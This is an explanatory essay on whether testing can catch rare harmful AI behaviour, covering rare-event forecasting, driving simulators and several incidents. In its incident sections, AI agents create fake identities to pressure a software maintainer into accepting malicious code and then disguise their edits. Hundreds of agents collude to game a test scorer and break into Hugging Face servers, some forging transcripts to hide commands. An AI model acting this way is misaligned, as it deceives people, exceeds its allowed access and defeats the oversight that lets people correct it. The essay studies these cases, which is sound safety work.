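Most of these experiments record what people and models say they would do, which, at least for people, is a poor predictor of what they actually do. Before Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment in the early 1960s, the people he asked expected almost nobody to obey an order to give another person the strongest electric shock. In the experiment, 26 of 40 volunteers did so, though the shocks were not real. In a questionnaire about the false invoice, far more people might likewise say they would refuse than would refuse at the charity.

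The gap between answering and acting could be narrower for models than for people, because a model produces both a recommendation and a command to a payment system as text. But the surrounding text differs between the two cases, and small changes in it can change what a model does, as the experiments with relabelled options and coding templates showed. A model that says it would hold an invoice might still pay it when it has access to the bank account and a long list of tasks to finish.

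In Payne's games, which offer a limited test, the models announced an intention on every turn before choosing an action. The action matched the announcement about 70% of the time. Claude kept to its announcements in 84% of cases at low levels of conflict, but in 70% of cases at middle levels it went further than it had announced. However, the rules made bluffing useful, and human leaders bluff too. A model's announced plan can therefore be a bad guide to its next move, but these figures don't show that it is a worse guide than a person's.

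People and a model may give the same answers to a questionnaire but act differently, or give different answers but act the same. Questionnaire results are therefore weaker evidence both for and against a difference that matters for safety. This limitation matters less when the model's job is to give advice, because a treasurer who asks whether to hold an invoice will act on the model's "no".

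## Rare conduct in forecasts, simulations and real incidents

Questionnaires and crisis games measure choices that occur often enough to be counted. The rare-decision objection concerns acts that a test of ordinary size would probably miss, so evidence on it must come from other sources. Some researchers extrapolate from a small test to rare behaviour. Others study driving, where programs that imitate people are common and the police keep records of human crashes. Further evidence comes from several incidents in 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems deceived or attacked real people and organisations.

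### Forecasting from a small test

If 1,000 prompts produce no bad answers, the rule of three only limits the rate of bad answers to about 0.3%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from the same 1,000 prompts. A prompt that gets a harmless answer once might get a harmful one if the tester repeated it 10,000 times. Jones and colleagues call the share of a prompt's answers that are harmful its elicitation probability, and they forecast the highest elicitation probability among many more prompts than they tested.

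1. They draw a sample of prompts from the mix that the model will receive in use.
2. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability p, either by repeating the prompt or by reading off the probability that the model gives to a particular bad answer.
3. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
4. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the relation between a score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it.
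5. They extend the line to the score that only one prompt in 100,000, say, would reach. This is the forecast for the worst prompt among 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution takes one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. This implies that if the worst elicitation probability is 10^−k, k shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In the table's invented example, k falls from 6 to 4 during the test, so each further step reduces it to two-thirds of its previous value.

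| Prompts | Worst elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | forecast |

Many low-risk prompts can also make a deployment risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk.

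They first tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk, which gives developers false confidence, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

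A second test is closer to the rare-decision objection. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give an assistant its role and personality. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions that offered it a chance to gain power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability that any system prompt would give the bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 on questions where no system prompt in the test had pushed that probability above one half. Those are the cases in which a developer needs a forecast. Forecasts of how many system prompts would push it above one half were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell curve.

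These results weaken the claim that testing cannot reveal rare behaviour, though they concern answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not predict what a model does in an open-ended task. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same mix. It can estimate how often a rare kind of prompt will cause trouble only if the test includes some prompts of that kind. It would not help much with a model like the one trained on poisonous fish recipes, which behaved well until a question mentioned a fishing trip. If no test prompt comes near the cue, the ten highest scores show no trend that leads to it. The longest extrapolation in the paper is by a factor of 1,000, and Jones and colleagues expect, but have not shown, that the method extends to billions of prompts.

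### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a more extreme version of the problem: how to estimate the probability of an output that never appears in the sample. They used language models with one, two or four layers, small enough to check the answers by brute force. The inputs were strings of words or word fragments drawn at random according to eight written rules, and the rare event was that the model's top choice for the next fragment was a particular one. They used about 4.3 billion runs to find the true probabilities and kept outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

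One approach, importance sampling, makes the rare event common in tests and then corrects the estimate to match its real frequency. Suppose a model pays a fraudulent invoice only if it contains a certain phrase, and even then only half of the time. The phrase appears in one fraudulent invoice in a million. A tester who finds the phrase can put it in every test invoice, see that the model pays half of them, and multiply that by one in a million to get the true rate, one in 2 million. Wu and Hilton's programs searched for such inputs by calculating how a change to each part of the input would affect the output.

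The other approach doesn't need to find an input that produces the event. In its more successful version, a program records the model's internal state for each of the 65,536 inputs and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 4.3 billion artificial states, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the output. This works well only if the two parts are also independent. Importance sampling was more accurate in the experiments, and both approaches outperformed ordinary sampling.

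Wu and Hilton were concerned with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only in training. A tester could define a mix of inputs broad enough to give every situation the model might meet in use a nonzero probability, then estimate how likely the model is to do something catastrophic. This would partly address the problem of situations missing from the test. But the method needs a mix of inputs that can be specified mathematically, and in these experiments each fragment of text was independent of the others, unlike in a real letter or invoice. The event was also a single fragment, while a plan to disable a monitoring system takes many steps.

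Later work has improved the estimates without removing these restrictions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) still predicts a single fragment, but it breaks the rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, nine stages that each have a one-in-ten probability give a one-in-a-billion event.

All of these methods estimate how often the system does something. Showing that the system closely imitates people, or that the ratio of its rate to theirs is within some limit, also requires the human rate, which nobody has measured for most catastrophic acts.

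### Simulated drivers and real crashes

Human drivers' crash rate is known. Engineers who test self-driving cars in simulation need the surrounding traffic to behave as it would with human drivers, including when people drive badly. If the simulated drivers crash too rarely or too often, the engineers will misjudge how safe the car is.

In *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism* (2023), Yan, Zou and colleagues simulated a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Roadside sensors had recorded each vehicle's position and heading 2.5 times a second. From these records, a neural network of the type used in language models learned to predict the next movements of all the vehicles together. It was trained against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell simulated driving from real driving.

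The network reproduced ordinary driving well, including speeds, distances between vehicles and how drivers give way at the entrance. On its own, though, it could produce unrealistically many crashes, which Yan and colleagues attribute mainly to two causes. Human drivers crash only about once per million miles, so the recordings contain very few crashes to learn from. Small errors also build up, as in Ross and Bagnell's analysis of imitation, and one vehicle's odd movement forces others to react.

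A rough calculation shows how a rare error can greatly raise a simulated driver's crash rate. Suppose the driver copies people perfectly except for a sudden swerve in one decision out of 10,000. At 2.5 decisions a second, it swerves about once every 67 minutes, which would hardly show in a comparison of speeds. If only one swerve in a thousand hits another vehicle, it crashes about once every 1,100 hours. A person driving at 30 miles an hour with an average crash rate crashes about once every 33,000 hours, so the simulated driver crashes about 30 times as often.

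Yan and colleagues added two components to correct the crash rate. A "conflict critic" checks whether the predicted movements would cause a crash in the next time step. If so, it lets the crash happen with a probability that depends on the type of crash. Otherwise, a "safety mapping network", which has learned physics and driving rules, changes the movements so that the vehicles miss each other. The researchers set the probabilities to match police reports from the roundabout. In about 15,000 simulated hours, the finished system had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout.

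Yan and colleagues adjusted the system to produce that agreement, so it is not independent evidence of good imitation. The close match in near misses is better evidence, because the adjustment targeted crashes. The correction also depended on records from this particular roundabout, which had the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Its rate per mile was nearly 200 times the average they give for human drivers, so that average would have been a poor target.

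Other simulators instead produce too few accidents. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) tested one driving program in two simulated environments. The program never crashed in SUMO, a standard traffic simulator designed to be free of accidents. In an environment built from data on real drivers, it had 276 accidents in about five million drives of 400 metres each.

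Newer simulators continue to add rare events separately. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) combines ordinary driving models with a model of human error, mainly inattention, and sets the error rates from Michigan crash data. *TeraSim* (2025) likewise adjusts how often dangerous events occur until the simulated accident rate matches real statistics. A follow-up to the first paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), repeats that an environment with realistic driving may still have the wrong rate of dangerous events. Its correction assumes that the crash rate from a given error is proportional to how often the error occurs, so twice as much red-light running would mean twice as many of the resulting crashes, even though other drivers might become more careful.

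Driving simulations are the best available support for the rare-decision objection, because they involve real imitators and the human crash rate is known. They show that an imitator can match people on everything that is easy to measure and still get the rate of rare, important events wrong. But a crash is usually a failure of attention or control, whereas the objection is mainly about choices, such as deciding to deceive an auditor. Language models also learn from far more data than one roundabout provides. We therefore can't use the simulations to estimate how wrong the rate would be for an AI assistant.

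### Invented people on Reddit

A team from the University of Zurich secretly tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison (2025) reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The Express Tribune reports in *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* that it involved more than 1,700 machine-written comments.

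Some of the comments claimed personal experience, with accounts posing as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Some comments described whole invented families to give an argument more weight, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*.

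The forum's moderators announced the experiment in April 2025, after it had ended. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's top lawyer said the company had not known about it. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of 404 Media's first article, adds that Reddit's spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the team's 34 accounts, hiding their posts without telling the owners. Spam filters can react to how an account behaves as well as to what it posts, so this doesn't show that the accounts were caught because of their prose.

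This is weak evidence about what AI systems do without human direction, because researchers ran the experiment and, as Willison notes, reviewed the comments before posting them. They were at least partly responsible for the false identities. People also invent identities online, and nobody knows how often they do so on this forum. The episode does show that machine text containing false claims about its author can be posted for months, in front of readers who came to argue, without causing a public alarm.

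### A security test that reached real people

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked AI agents to break into simulated computer networks. An agent here is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

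Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

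AISI's security team discovered the incident when it noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, then reviewed the transcripts with automated scans and by hand. AISI blames several features of its own test. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI doesn't know how far the agents understood that the people were real. Some runs with correct instructions also went wrong, so the faulty prompts don't fully explain the incident.

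In this situation, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs with that model, or 21%. The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier agent had left online, so the figure may not hold in another test. Still, this differs greatly from the imitator that goes wrong at random in one decision out of a million. A model may misbehave quite often in one kind of situation but extremely rarely over all its uses, because that situation is rare.

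A small test can easily miss such conduct. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, misbehaved in one run out of 35. If that is its true rate, another 35 independent runs would have about a 36% chance of showing no misbehavior.

### Hundreds of agents against Hugging Face

A larger incident took place at OpenAI earlier that month. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examines what followed.

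OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about how to fool the program that would score their work. On 11 July, agents broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to learn how the scoring worked. About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of those involved were copies of an internal research model and about 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol.

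The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They joined because they expected the results to help the group cheat, and because they generally tended to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. A comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a LessWrong copy of the report, mentions one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

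As in the AISI test, the overall rate is misleading. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, then at most 3.5% of them attacked Hugging Face, compared with over 90% of those already on the board. A single agent had set up the main board. If each of 20,000 agents had only a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would do it would be about 98%. Once the board existed, the other agents that found it were in a situation that no single-agent test would include. A forecast from agents working alone would have failed for the same reason, since the method of Jones and colleagues requires the test to come from the same mix as real use.

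The near-unanimity also resembles the invented case in which all 100 copies of a model obey the charity's director. Most of the copies that had the opportunity took it, which counts against Carlsmith's hope that people could use well-behaved copies to contain the others.

Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of this material, although copies of the same model had joined the attack. They caught some of its errors and expect that others remain. The main numbers are probably about right, but the investigators are less sure why agents acted as they did.

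### What exposed the conduct

The next table compares how these incidents came to light with what a text detector might have contributed.

| Incident | How it came to light | What a text detector could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit experiment | The moderators announced it after it had ended | That a machine wrote comments claiming human experiences |
| AISI test | A security alert, followed by a review of transcripts | That the people pressing the maintainer might not be real |
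| Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and investigators later read messages and transcripts | Nothing of use, since OpenAI knew that machines wrote the messages |

A detector would have been most useful on Reddit. A comment that begins "as a Black man" makes a false claim if a machine wrote it, so correctly flagging the comment as machine-written would also have exposed the lie. But Pangram's best results come from full documents, and we can't tell from them how many short forum comments it would catch.

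In the AISI test, flagging the fake identities' messages as AI-written might have made the maintainer more suspicious. It wouldn't have shown that the code was malicious, and many honest programmers now use AI to write both code and messages. The maintainer could reject the code by examining what it did.

At OpenAI, many of the agents' messages were long strings of capitals and underscores, obviously written by a machine. This was equally obvious when an agent asked for help with its assigned task and when it organised the attack.

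Records of actions were far more informative than style in both of the 2026 cases, but they can also be unreliable. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so some developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such alterations in at least 96 transcripts. All of these were small, obvious trials, but more skilful alterations would have been harder to find.

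### Whether people would have done the same

Developers train models like those in the 2026 incidents with rewards for finishing difficult tasks, so the agents were not pure imitators of people. OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained its internal model. AISI's main explanation is that the agent pursued its goal persistently. The incidents may be cases of an imitator acting differently from the people it imitates on rare occasions, but they fit Cohen and Hutter's view, that the danger lies in agents trained for competence, at least as well. They are examples of AI systems behaving well in most runs and badly in a few, but no one showed that the agents' text could pass as human, so they are not examples of undetectable imitators.

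It is also unclear how much the conduct differed from what people would do. People attack software projects, lie to strangers and cheat on tests, and some join in wrongdoing because their colleagues have. Most readers will expect more than one in ten security professionals to refuse to join an attack on an outside company that was meant to improve a test score. They are probably right, though the volunteers in Milgram's experiment behaved much worse than people had predicted.

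Researchers could measure the human rate with far less effort than a one-in-a-million event would require, because the agents behaved this way so often once the situation arose. They could give security professionals the same impossible task in a closed simulation of the internet, with a message board where hundreds of apparent colleagues were already planning the attack. If none of 50 participants joined in, the human rate in that situation would be at most about 6%, compared with more than 90% for the agents.
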